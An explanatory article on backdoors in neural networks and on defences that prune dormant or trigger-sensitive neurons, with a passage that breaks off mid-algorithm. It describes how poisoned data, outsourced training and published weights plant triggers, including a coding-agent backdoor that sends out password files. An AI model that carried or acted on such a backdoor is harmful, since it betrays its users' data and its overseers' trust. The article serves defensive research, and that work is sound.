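# Pruning dormant neurons to remove backdoors, and why backdoors survive safety training

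## Backdoors, neurons and how a defence is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour it produces is called the payload. On all other inputs the network behaves as its owner expects, so backdoors are hard to notice in ordinary testing, which uses inputs without the trigger.

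The best-known example concerns road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Among the training images they put copies of stop signs that carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and the label "speed limit". The finished network read 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. On unaltered images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

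In a language model, the payload can be an action. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and repair bugs. The trigger is a short comment in code, and the payload is a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. Without the comment, the agent works on the same code normally. Before any further training, the trigger worked in all 100 test cases on each of three models. An attacker can activate the backdoor without talking to the agent, by leaving the comment in a file that the agent later opens.

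Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered so that a network without a backdoor gets them wrong. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that one backdoor trigger works on any input, whereas an adversarial alteration usually has to be fitted to a particular image and works poorly on others. Backdoors are also trained into the network deliberately, while adversarial examples exploit accidental flaws.

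### How backdoors get in, and what the defender has

The least demanding way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so even without access to the model, an attacker may be able to add examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), research on attacks against the fine-tuning of language models most commonly assumes that the attacker poisons the data.

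Outsourced training gives the attacker far more control. The customer sends a dataset and a network design to a cloud service and receives finished weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A dishonest service can alter the data, change the training procedure or set some of the weights by hand.

The remaining way for a backdoor to get in is through a downloaded model. Few developers now train a large model from scratch. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, whose coding model Composer 2 starts from Kimi K2.5, another company's model. Whoever publishes the starting model can train a backdoor into it or edit its weights directly. Li and colleagues describe an editing method, BadEdit, that needs only about 15 examples. In their tests, though, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. Attackers can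 also publish a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra weights that users merge into a model they already have.

Most research on removing backdoors assumes that the defender has received a model someone else trained. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) sets out the usual assumptions. The attacker had full control of training. The defender has the weights and a set of clean data that the attacker has not seen, and can run, inspect and change the network, but does not know the trigger or which training examples were poisoned. The clean set is often small. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, the defences based on fine-tuning receive 5% of the original training data.

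Removing a backdoor is much harder when the defender doesn't know the trigger, because they can't train the network to respond normally to it. They have to find the backdoor by looking inside the network for parts that don't seem necessary for processing ordinary inputs.

### Neurons, channels and heads

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation:

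activation = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In image networks φ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so it has no effect on the next layer. Liu and colleagues call a neuron in that state "dormant". Because a neuron may be silent on one image and active on the next, in practice its activation is averaged over many clean inputs, and it counts as dormant if the average is zero or close to it. A trigger-sensitive neuron is one whose activity changes markedly when the trigger appears, whether or not it is dormant on clean inputs. A neuron can be both. Gu and colleagues, for example, found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their road sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the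 picture. But a dormant neuron need not be trigger-sensitive, or vice versa, and a defender without the trigger can observe only whether a neuron is dormant.

Pruning a neuron means deleting it or, equivalently, fixing its output at zero. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, a convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The activations from one filter form a map called a channel. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights and respond to the same kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant, wherever it occurs. Removing just one of them would achieve little, so when researchers speak of pruning a neuron in a convolutional layer, they mean removing the whole channel. The last convolutional layer of the road sign network has 256 channels.

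Language models are built differently. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds to these vectors through two kinds of component. An attention head carries information from one token to another. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and those before it, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's vector. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time and contains ordinary neurons.

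Pruning sets an attention head's contribution or an MLP neuron's activation to zero. Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their dormant neurons have activations near zero rather than exactly zero, and someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as dormant. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a gentler intervention, which made the attention weights of single heads uniform so that a head averaged over all tokens equally and could no longer pick out the trigger. Attacks then failed more often, and the largest effects came from heads in two particular layers.

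### Measuring a defence

Almost every study reports attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right.

ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the payload) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

clean accuracy = (clean inputs answered correctly) ÷ (all clean inputs)

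Some backdoors cause errors without targeting a specific output. For these, Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs).

High clean accuracy is no evidence that a network is safe. An attacker wants it to stay high, since a customer would reject a network that performed badly. The road sign network lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy, and in an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues with handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points.

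A low ASR is not enough by itself either, because a defence can achieve it by wrecking the network. If a defence leaves a ten-class classifier answering "frog" to everything, and the attacker's target was "truck", the ASR is zero but the classifier is useless. Something close to this happens midway through the three-stage defence in *DLP* (2024). On one attack, the second stage cut ASR from 99.99% to 0.02% but left clean accuracy at 45.93%. The last stage raised clean accuracy to 91.93%, with ASR at zero. Researchers therefore commonly set a floor on clean accuracy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for example, stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

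Wu and colleagues also report a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = ½ × [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose the "frog" classifier had 93% clean accuracy and 100% ASR before the defence, and 10% and 0% after. The defence ruined the network, yet it scores ½ × (1.00 − 0.83 + 1), or about 0.59, which is better than leaving the network alone. It is therefore safer to report clean accuracy and ASR separately. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly, is a useful third measure. If a defence makes the network read a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign instead of a speed limit, ASR improves, but the network still misreads the sign and the driver is not much safer.

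Even the loss of clean accuracy is harder to interpret than it looks. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran each defence on a backdoored network and on a twin trained with the same recipe but almost no poison (ten images at most). The twin has no backdoor, so removing one cannot explain any accuracy it loses. Plain fine-tuning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 points, while ABL, a defence that tries to isolate poisoned examples and unlearn them, lowered it by 33 points. Xu and colleagues also found that three of the sixteen attacks in the benchmark came with a training schedule that left the victim network under-trained. On those networks, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy instead of lowering it.

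Computing ASR requires the trigger, which the experimenter has but a real defender does not, so a defender could not use ASR to decide how much to prune. The benchmark used ASR in this way to tune one pruning method, adversarial neuron pruning. When Xu and colleagues substituted a rule that did not use ASR, the twins' loss of accuracy rose from 2.49 points to 6.44. Zero is not always the right target for ASR, because a clean network also makes mistakes and some of them happen to match the payload. The twins that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean had ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%.

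Researchers who test language models must also decide what counts as the payload. This is easy for Zhan and colleagues, because the agent either issues the malicious command or does not. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether an answer is abusive or refuses without good reason. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, *Backdoor Collapse* uses a list of stock refusals such as "I cannot" and counts every answer that contains none of them as a successful attack. Under that rule, a ruined model that produces gibberish would have an ASR near 100%, the reverse of the "frog" classifier. ASRs from different studies of language models are therefore not directly comparable.

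Each experiment also needs to check clean performance, because a backdoored model may not perform normally on clean inputs. Zhan and colleagues measured clean performance as the share of 300 software repair tasks that an agent completes. Planting the backdoor cut their largest model's score from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer who ran the benchmark would almost certainly notice. Their smaller models started at zero and improved slightly.

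### Later training

A model's new owner usually trains it further before using it, and this may disturb a backdoor even if nobody suspects one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more frequent. Zhan and colleagues gave their coding agents full reward for repairing a bug and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one. For a chatbot, the scores commonly come from human preferences.

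In adversarial training, the developer also searches for inputs, or small disturbances inside the network, that cause bad behaviour, and then trains the model to behave well despite them. In Vaccine, a method that Li and colleagues review, an inner loop finds the disturbance that most damages the model's safe responses, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to withstand it.

Developers use all three methods in safety training, which aims to make a language model helpful and harmless. Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains no trigger. A backdoor's persistence is how well it still works after either kind of training, measured by ASR.

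A defender with only the weights and some clean data can edit the network directly, train it further, or do both. Fine-pruning does both by removing the least active neurons and then fine-tuning what remains. Two questions are whether a backdoor can be removed without ruining the rest of the network, and whether ordinary later training removes it anyway. On the second question, Goldblum and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning a whole network virtually eliminates a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found in 2026 that it greatly weakened theirs, but that some of the attacks still worked.

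## Dormant neurons and the argument for fine-pruning

The argument for pruning as a defence against backdoors starts from the claim that a trained network has more neurons than its task requires. A backdoor uses some of the spare neurons, which stay dormant on clean inputs, so deleting dormant neurons can remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean data is not enough by itself because it leaves the weights of dormant neurons unchanged. Liu and colleagues combined these claims in 2018 and concluded that a defender should prune first and then fine-tune. Later experiments have supported some of the claims more than others.

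### Where the backdoor sits

The argument for fine-pruning starts from the success of backdoor attacks. If a network can learn to misread signs that have a sticker on them and still read other signs about as well as before, it must have had spare capacity. Gu and colleagues pictured the ideal attack as two networks, one for the ordinary task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that gives the attacker's answer whenever the second network detects the trigger. An attacker cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the design. Training on poisoned data therefore has to fit both functions into one network, and it is an open question whether the two functions end up in different neurons.

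There is good evidence for spare capacity. Engineers had long pruned networks to make them cheaper to run, and Liu and colleagues could delete more than two thirds of the channels in a layer with little loss of accuracy. But spare capacity does not settle where a backdoor goes. A network could use the same neurons for both functions and still have idle ones left over. (Liu and colleagues went on to build such networks deliberately, to defeat their own pruning defence.)

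The evidence on location comes from the three groups of channels in the road sign network that respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found them by comparing each channel's average activation on clean images with its average on images containing the trigger. The trigger made no difference to the other channels. In their handwritten digit networks, some filters as early as the first layer appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, but they found no such filters in the road sign network. Their explanation is that signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network builds its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complicated shapes.

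A difference in averages shows that some neurons respond to the trigger, but not that they produce the payload. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that. They adapted the American network to Swedish signs by keeping its convolutional layers and training the later layers from scratch. The same neurons fired when the trigger appeared, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the incoming weights of those neurons by 20 before adapting the network, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, so the neurons do account for much of the backdoor's effect. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which suggests that the neurons, though mostly inactive on clean images, still responded to some clean Swedish signs.

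Liu and colleagues also found, in two more networks, that some channels of the last convolutional layer were active on triggered inputs and silent on clean ones. The first network recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses that made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and its trigger was a noise pattern that made it answer with the next digit up, or with zero when the digit was nine.

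All these networks are convolutional, and the pattern did not hold for a simpler design. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained networks of five fully connected layers, with 512 ReLU neurons each, to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Their trigger was a slight variation in a packet field that normally stays constant, and it made the networks classify an attack as harmless. They pruned neurons in order of average activation, in all layers, in only the first layer and in only the last, but the backdoor survived each time. It also survived when they ranked neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly. When they correlated each neuron's activation with the presence of the trigger, they found many values between 0 and 1, and concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. The failed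 pruning supports this more strongly than the correlations, which are indirect evidence because a neuron can vary with the trigger without contributing to the misclassification.

Another objection applies to payloads that depend on the true class of the input, as in the spoken digit attack. The network must still recognise the input before it can give the attacker's wrong answer. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that such a network therefore processes triggered and clean inputs so similarly that it has no separate backdoor neurons to prune. This is plausible for the part of the network that recognises the digit, but the part that detects the trigger could still be separate. Gu and colleagues saw dedicated trigger filters in handwritten digit networks with this kind of payload, and the spoken digit network also had visible backdoor neurons.

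### Pruning by average activation

The pruning defence of Liu and colleagues requires only that the defender can run the network on clean inputs. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Rank the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Delete the lowest-ranked neuron that remains, and measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat the third step until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

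They pruned only the last convolutional layer, one channel at a time. They chose this layer because later layers encode features sparsely, with few channels active for any one feature, so deleting a channel there changes the network's behavior more. They stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

Pruning has roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that are active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. Next, the defender removes neurons that are active on triggered inputs but not on clean ones, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts to remove neurons that are active on clean inputs. Clean accuracy drops, and the stopping rule ends the process.

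In all three of their networks, ASR fell sharply after 68% to 82% of the channels had been pruned, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender cannot see ASR fall, though, and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops. With the 4% rule, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Researchers still use much the same rule. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses fine-pruning as a baseline for models that describe images and answer questions about them. It tries pruning ratios from 10% to 95%, picks the largest that keeps clean performance within 2.5% of the starting level, and then fine-tunes for two passes over 1,000 clean samples.

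The order of the phases suggests that the backdoor neurons had average activations slightly above zero on clean inputs. If they had output exactly zero on every clean input, they would have tied with the neurons that do nothing for the lowest average, and the defender would have deleted the two kinds in no particular order. Instead, the useless neurons mostly went first. Whether the average is exactly zero or slightly above it hardly matters for pruning, but it matters a good deal for fine-tuning, as the gradients below show.

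### A toy network

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the mechanism. Neuron h is 1 on some clean inputs and 0 on the others, and the network uses it to tell class A from class B. Neuron d responds to the trigger t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent:

d = ReLU(2t − 1)

The network computes one score for each of three classes and answers with the highest:

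A = h

B = 1 − h

C = 5d − 1

Without the trigger, d = ReLU(−1) = 0, so C scores −1, which is never the highest score. With the trigger, d = ReLU(1) = 1, so C scores 4, which is higher than A or B can score.

| Input | h | d | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | C |
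| Trigger, d deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| Trigger, d deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | B |

Suppose h is 1 on half of the clean inputs. A defender who knows nothing about the trigger measures an average activation of 0.5 for h and 0 for d, and deletes d first. The answers on clean inputs don't change, because d contributed nothing to them, and the answers on triggered inputs become correct. If the defender then deleted h, the scores would be 0, 1 and −1 for every input. The network would always answer B and get half of the clean inputs wrong, which is a small example of the third phase.

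The toy network is built to satisfy the argument's assumptions. Only the backdoor uses one of its neurons, and that neuron is exactly zero on clean inputs. If h also carried part of the trigger signal, the defender would have to choose between keeping some of the backdoor and losing the ability to recognize class A.

### Why clean fine-tuning can miss a silent neuron

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. (The loss, L, is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) Take a ReLU neuron with inputs xᵢ, incoming weights wᵢ, weighted sum z (bias included) and activation a = ReLU(z). It feeds unit k of the next layer through an outgoing weight vₖ:

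sₖ = vₖa + (contributions from other neurons)

By the chain rule, the gradients for one training example are

∂L/∂vₖ = (∂L/∂sₖ) × a

∂L/∂wᵢ = [Σₖ (∂L/∂sₖ) × vₖ] × ReLU′(z) × xᵢ

The gradient for the bias is the same as the second expression without xᵢ. When z is negative, the activation a is 0, so the gradient of every outgoing weight is 0. The slope of the ReLU, ReLU′(z), is also 0, so the gradients of the incoming weights and the bias are 0 as well. If z is negative on every clean example, the sum of the gradients is also 0, and gradient updates never change these weights, however long the defender trains. In a convolutional layer the condition is stricter, because the channel has to be off at every position of every clean image.

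In the toy network, z for neuron d is −1 on all clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data does not change the 2 and the −1 that the attacker set inside d, or the outgoing 5. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason to combine fine-tuning with pruning. The neurons that fine-tuning cannot change have the lowest clean activations, so pruning removes them.

Most training procedures do exert one other force on the weights. Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, regardless of the data. With learning rate η, decay coefficient λ and gradient g, the update is

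w ← w − η(g + λw)

and when g is zero, this becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w

A silent neuron's weights therefore shrink, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies a weight by 0.999995. A defender with 2,500 clean images, in batches of 128, takes about 20 steps per pass through the data, so after 100 passes the weight still has 99% of its original size. In the toy network, if decay shrinks the 2, the −1 and the 5 together and everything else stays fixed, the trigger stops working after they shrink by about 37%, which would take more than 90,000 steps.

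The derivation is sound, but it applies only to neurons that are off on all the clean data, and the backdoors that Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) studied in speech networks evidently did not depend on such neurons alone. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, they deleted neurons one at a time and measured how the loss changed on clean and on triggered inputs. They classed a neuron as a backdoor neuron if deleting it weakened the backdoor but improved the clean task, and as hybrid if deleting it harmed both. On most of 50 clean samples, backdoor and hybrid neurons had larger gradients than the neurons that served only the clean task. Removing a truly dormant neuron should leave the clean loss unchanged, so the neurons in both groups were presumably active on clean speech, and fine-tuning could change their weights.

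### What fine-pruning achieved

The fine-tuning stage of fine-pruning was meant to recover the accuracy lost in pruning. It can also weaken what remains of the backdoor, because the neurons left after pruning are the ones that clean data activates, so they receive gradients during fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning on the three networks. The starting attack success rates differ by about one percentage point from those in their pruning experiment.

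| Network | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The traffic sign results fit the argument best, because fine-tuning alone barely affected the backdoor and pruning first made a large difference. The spoken digit results fit it partly. Fine-tuning alone removed nearly half of the attack's success, so some of that backdoor must have depended on weights that clean data could change. Pruning alone left an attack success rate of 13%, and fine-tuning after pruning lowered it to 2%, so each stage removed something the other missed.

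The defence helped substantially on traffic signs, even though the ASR remained at 28.8%. This attack was untargeted, so any misreading of a sign with a sticker counted as a success. Under the formula for untargeted attacks, an ASR of 28.8% at 87.3% clean accuracy means that the network read about 62% of the triggered signs correctly, up from less than 1% before the defence. It still misread more than a third of the signs with stickers, which is too many for use in a car.

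Fine-tuning took minutes on the graphics processors that Liu and colleagues used, whereas training a large image network from scratch could take days. Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised accuracy for traffic signs. Preserving accuracy depends on having enough clean data, however. Goldblum and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a small dataset can seriously damage a model's performance. Xu and colleagues later measured the loss by running fine-pruning on their almost unpoisoned twin networks, which lost 3.79 points of accuracy with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.

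Fine-pruning did far worse in the speech experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. On a ResNet, it reduced average ASR from 91.72% to 25.04%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.54% to 31.62%. This result may reflect how far they pruned more than whether the principle is sound. A 4% limit on lost accuracy would have stopped the pruning much earlier, and the competing method that Zhou and colleagues propose kept 90.40% accuracy with the same amount of data. The result on an LSTM, which processes sound as a sequence, is harder to dismiss, because ASR stayed at 79.57% even though clean accuracy fell to 70.85%.

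### Why fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor

The face network does not fit the argument. It had clearly visible backdoor neurons, which clean fine-tuning should have left unchanged according to the gradient derivation. But fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% without lowering clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

The silent neurons may have stayed as they were while the network changed around them. The derivation shows only that the weights into and out of a silent neuron don't change. Fine-tuning on clean data still changes the earlier layers, which supply the neuron's input on a triggered image, and the neuron's effect on the answer also depends on the scores of the other classes. In the toy network, the score for class C includes a constant of −1 that is not part of neuron d. If the network turns scores into probabilities in the usual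 way, C receives a probability of about 9% on every clean input, although no clean input belongs to it, so fine-tuning pushes the constant down. Once the constant is below −4, the triggered score for C is less than 1 and the correct class wins again, although neuron d has not changed. Fine-tuning could also achieve this by raising the scores of the correct classes above 4, the original triggered score for C. In the face network, the target was a real person who also had clean photographs, which would counteract some of this but not necessarily all of it.

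The backdoor neurons may also have been slightly active on clean data. Sunglasses resemble ordinary glasses, and some of the 1,283 people in the clean data probably wore glasses. Their pictures could activate the neurons, and fine-tuning would then weaken the neurons' link to the wrong person. Clean speech and traffic scenes contain fewer things that resemble a burst of artificial noise or a Post-it note, which would explain why fine-tuning did less against those backdoors. This is conjecture, but it agrees with the order in which pruning removed the neurons.

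A later study suggests that whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the amount of poison. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, and varied the share of poisoned training images. For three of the attacks, clean fine-tuning worked when the share was 10% or more and failed when it was 5% or less. With a patch trigger and 1% poison, ASR after fine-tuning was still 99.83%. At high shares, retraining only the last layer was enough to bring ASR below 5%. In the activations that enter the last layer, triggered images formed a separate cluster with 10% poison, but were mixed with clean images of the target class with 1%. Min and colleagues concluded that a backdoor is easy to remove when its features are well separated from those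 of clean images.

Liu and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that separation protected the backdoor from fine-tuning. The two accounts are compatible only if "separate" has a different meaning in each. Triggered images can form their own cluster even when every neuron involved is also somewhat active on clean images, and fine-tuning can then change all the relevant weights. The 2018 argument covers the special case in which the neurons are silent on clean images, so fine-tuning cannot change all the relevant weights.

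The face attack fits the finding on poison, because 180 of the 1,283 people, or 14%, had the sunglasses added to their training images. The other two networks fit it less well. About 9% of the spoken digit samples carried the trigger, and fine-tuning only partly worked. The traffic sign data included a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of the data was poisoned, yet fine-tuning did worst there. The tasks, network designs and payloads all differed, so three cases cannot isolate the effect of the poison, but a high share of it does not guarantee that fine-tuning will succeed.

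The most extensive re-test, by Xu and colleagues in 2026, makes the face result look less exceptional. On networks backdoored with the BadNets patch at 10% poison, fine-tuning alone brought ASR down to 5% or less in all 11 training runs, the same success rate as fine-pruning. In a separate set-up of their own, with a slightly different network and 5% poison, fine-tuning alone succeeded in only 1 of 8 runs. The lower share of poison may be the reason, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

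They also found that the outcome depends on how the attacker trained the network. The 11 successful runs came from networks whose learning rate had declined gradually towards zero during training. On those networks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD (a variant of fine-tuning) together succeeded in all 33 attempts. When Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and changed nothing else, the same methods succeeded in 15 of 33 attempts. A defender who receives a finished network usually has no control over its training schedule and may not know what it was.

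For some other attacks, the order of pruning and fine-tuning matters little because neither does much. Xu and colleagues tried the same three methods, again at a 10% poisoning rate, on four attacks that spread the trigger faintly over the whole image instead of confining it to a patch. One of 69 attempts succeeded. Min and colleagues had reported that fine-tuning worked on one of these attacks, Blended, at the same poisoning rate, but they used a different training recipe. For such triggers, pruning by clean activation either removes the wrong neurons or cannot remove enough of the right ones before accuracy falls too far.

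## Other ways to find the neurons to remove

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation on clean inputs, which is only indirectly related to the trigger. Since 2019 researchers have proposed other rules, which select neurons by their response to a reconstructed trigger, their behaviour when the network is perturbed, or their weights and statistics. Several of the papers report cutting attack success rates to a few per cent, but some of the rules did much worse when other researchers tested them.

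### Dormant neurons and trigger-sensitive neurons

Fine-pruning works when the neurons that detect the trigger are also dormant on clean inputs. Two extra neurons for the toy network, where h is 1 on half of the clean inputs and t is 1 when the trigger is present, show how the two properties can come apart:

p = ReLU(h + 2t)

q = ReLU(t − 3)

Without the trigger, p equals h and averages 0.5. With the trigger, p rises by 2, so it is trigger-sensitive but not dormant, and fine-pruning is no more likely to delete p than h. Neuron q outputs 0 with or without the trigger, so it is dormant but not trigger-sensitive. Fine-pruning deletes q early, but this has no effect on the backdoor.

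Real networks contain neurons like p. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) picked out the 1% of neurons in the next-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. In a traffic sign network, these neurons had an average activation of 42.86 on clean images and 304.05 on triggered ones. In a face recognition network, the averages were 137.21 and 1,172.29. A few of these neurons could have been dormant on clean images, but the groups as a whole clearly were not.

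*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor that hardly weakened when the neurons least active on clean inputs were pruned. The attack was on spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, and it was clean-label, meaning that the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points left ASR unchanged in three of the test cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper's explanation is that an attacker who only poisons data cannot create unused neurons, so the trigger has to share neurons with clean inputs. That cannot be true in general, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoor through poisoned data and found channels that responded only to the trigger. Whether a backdoor survives pruning may depend more on whether the poisoned examples are correctly labeled than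 on how the backdoor was planted.

An experimenter who has the trigger can measure sensitivity directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change of channel k as

TACₖ = average over inputs x of ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x with trigger)‖

where aₖ is the channel's map of activations. A defender cannot compute this without the trigger, so a selection rule has to rely on something else that goes along with it.

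### Reconstructing the trigger

One solution is to reconstruct the trigger from the network. Wang and colleagues think of a backdoor as a shortcut. A network without one should classify every image as a stop sign only after large changes to the pixels. If a small patch is enough, the network probably has a backdoor for that class.

For each class c, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn an image x into

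x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the image the pattern covers there. The search minimises

loss(f(x′), c) + λ × (sum of m)

over clean images, where f is the network. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class c, and the second keeps the pattern small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that the pattern sent more than 99% of clean images to class c. They then compared the sizes of the masks and flagged any class whose mask was unusually small, by a standard test for outliers. The test flagged the target class in all six of their backdoored networks and flagged nothing in the clean counterparts.

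The defender compares each neuron's activation on clean images with its activation on images that carry the reconstructed trigger, and prunes the neurons with the largest difference first. The defender stops when the reconstructed trigger no longer works, a signal that fine-pruning lacks.

In the traffic sign network, deleting about 30% of the neurons in the next-to-last layer brought ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The backdoor was highly redundant and still worked when only the top 1% of neurons in that layer were active. In the face network, which had only 160 neurons in that layer, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. Wang and colleagues deleted at most 8% of that layer in all four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, and ASR fell below 1% while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

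The method fails when the reconstruction activates different neurons from the real trigger. This happened with the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one such network, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested only the reconstruction would have believed that the backdoor was nearly gone. Unlearning with the same imperfect reconstruction reduced the real trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

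Large triggers are another problem, because the outlier test assumes a small one. In the traffic sign network, the test stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The search is also slow for networks with many classes. It took 5.2 hours for the face network, which has a class for each of 1,283 people, though a version that abandoned unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

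### Disturbing the network

The defender can also perturb the network and see which neurons cause errors. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed each neuron's weights and bias by a limited percentage, chosen to harm performance on clean images as much as possible. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under the same limit, and in most of these errors they predicted the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang argue that a backdoor neuron's output is close to zero on clean images, but a small change to its weights or bias can switch it on.

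Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It looks for the masks that solve

min over m of { α × L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

Here L is the average loss on clean data, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by that neuron's number. Every entry of δ and ξ lies between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second term keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance within the limit, and so favours low masks for neurons that do great damage when disturbed. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

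The algorithm is simpler than the formula suggests:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, choose a random disturbance within the limit, and move it one step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.
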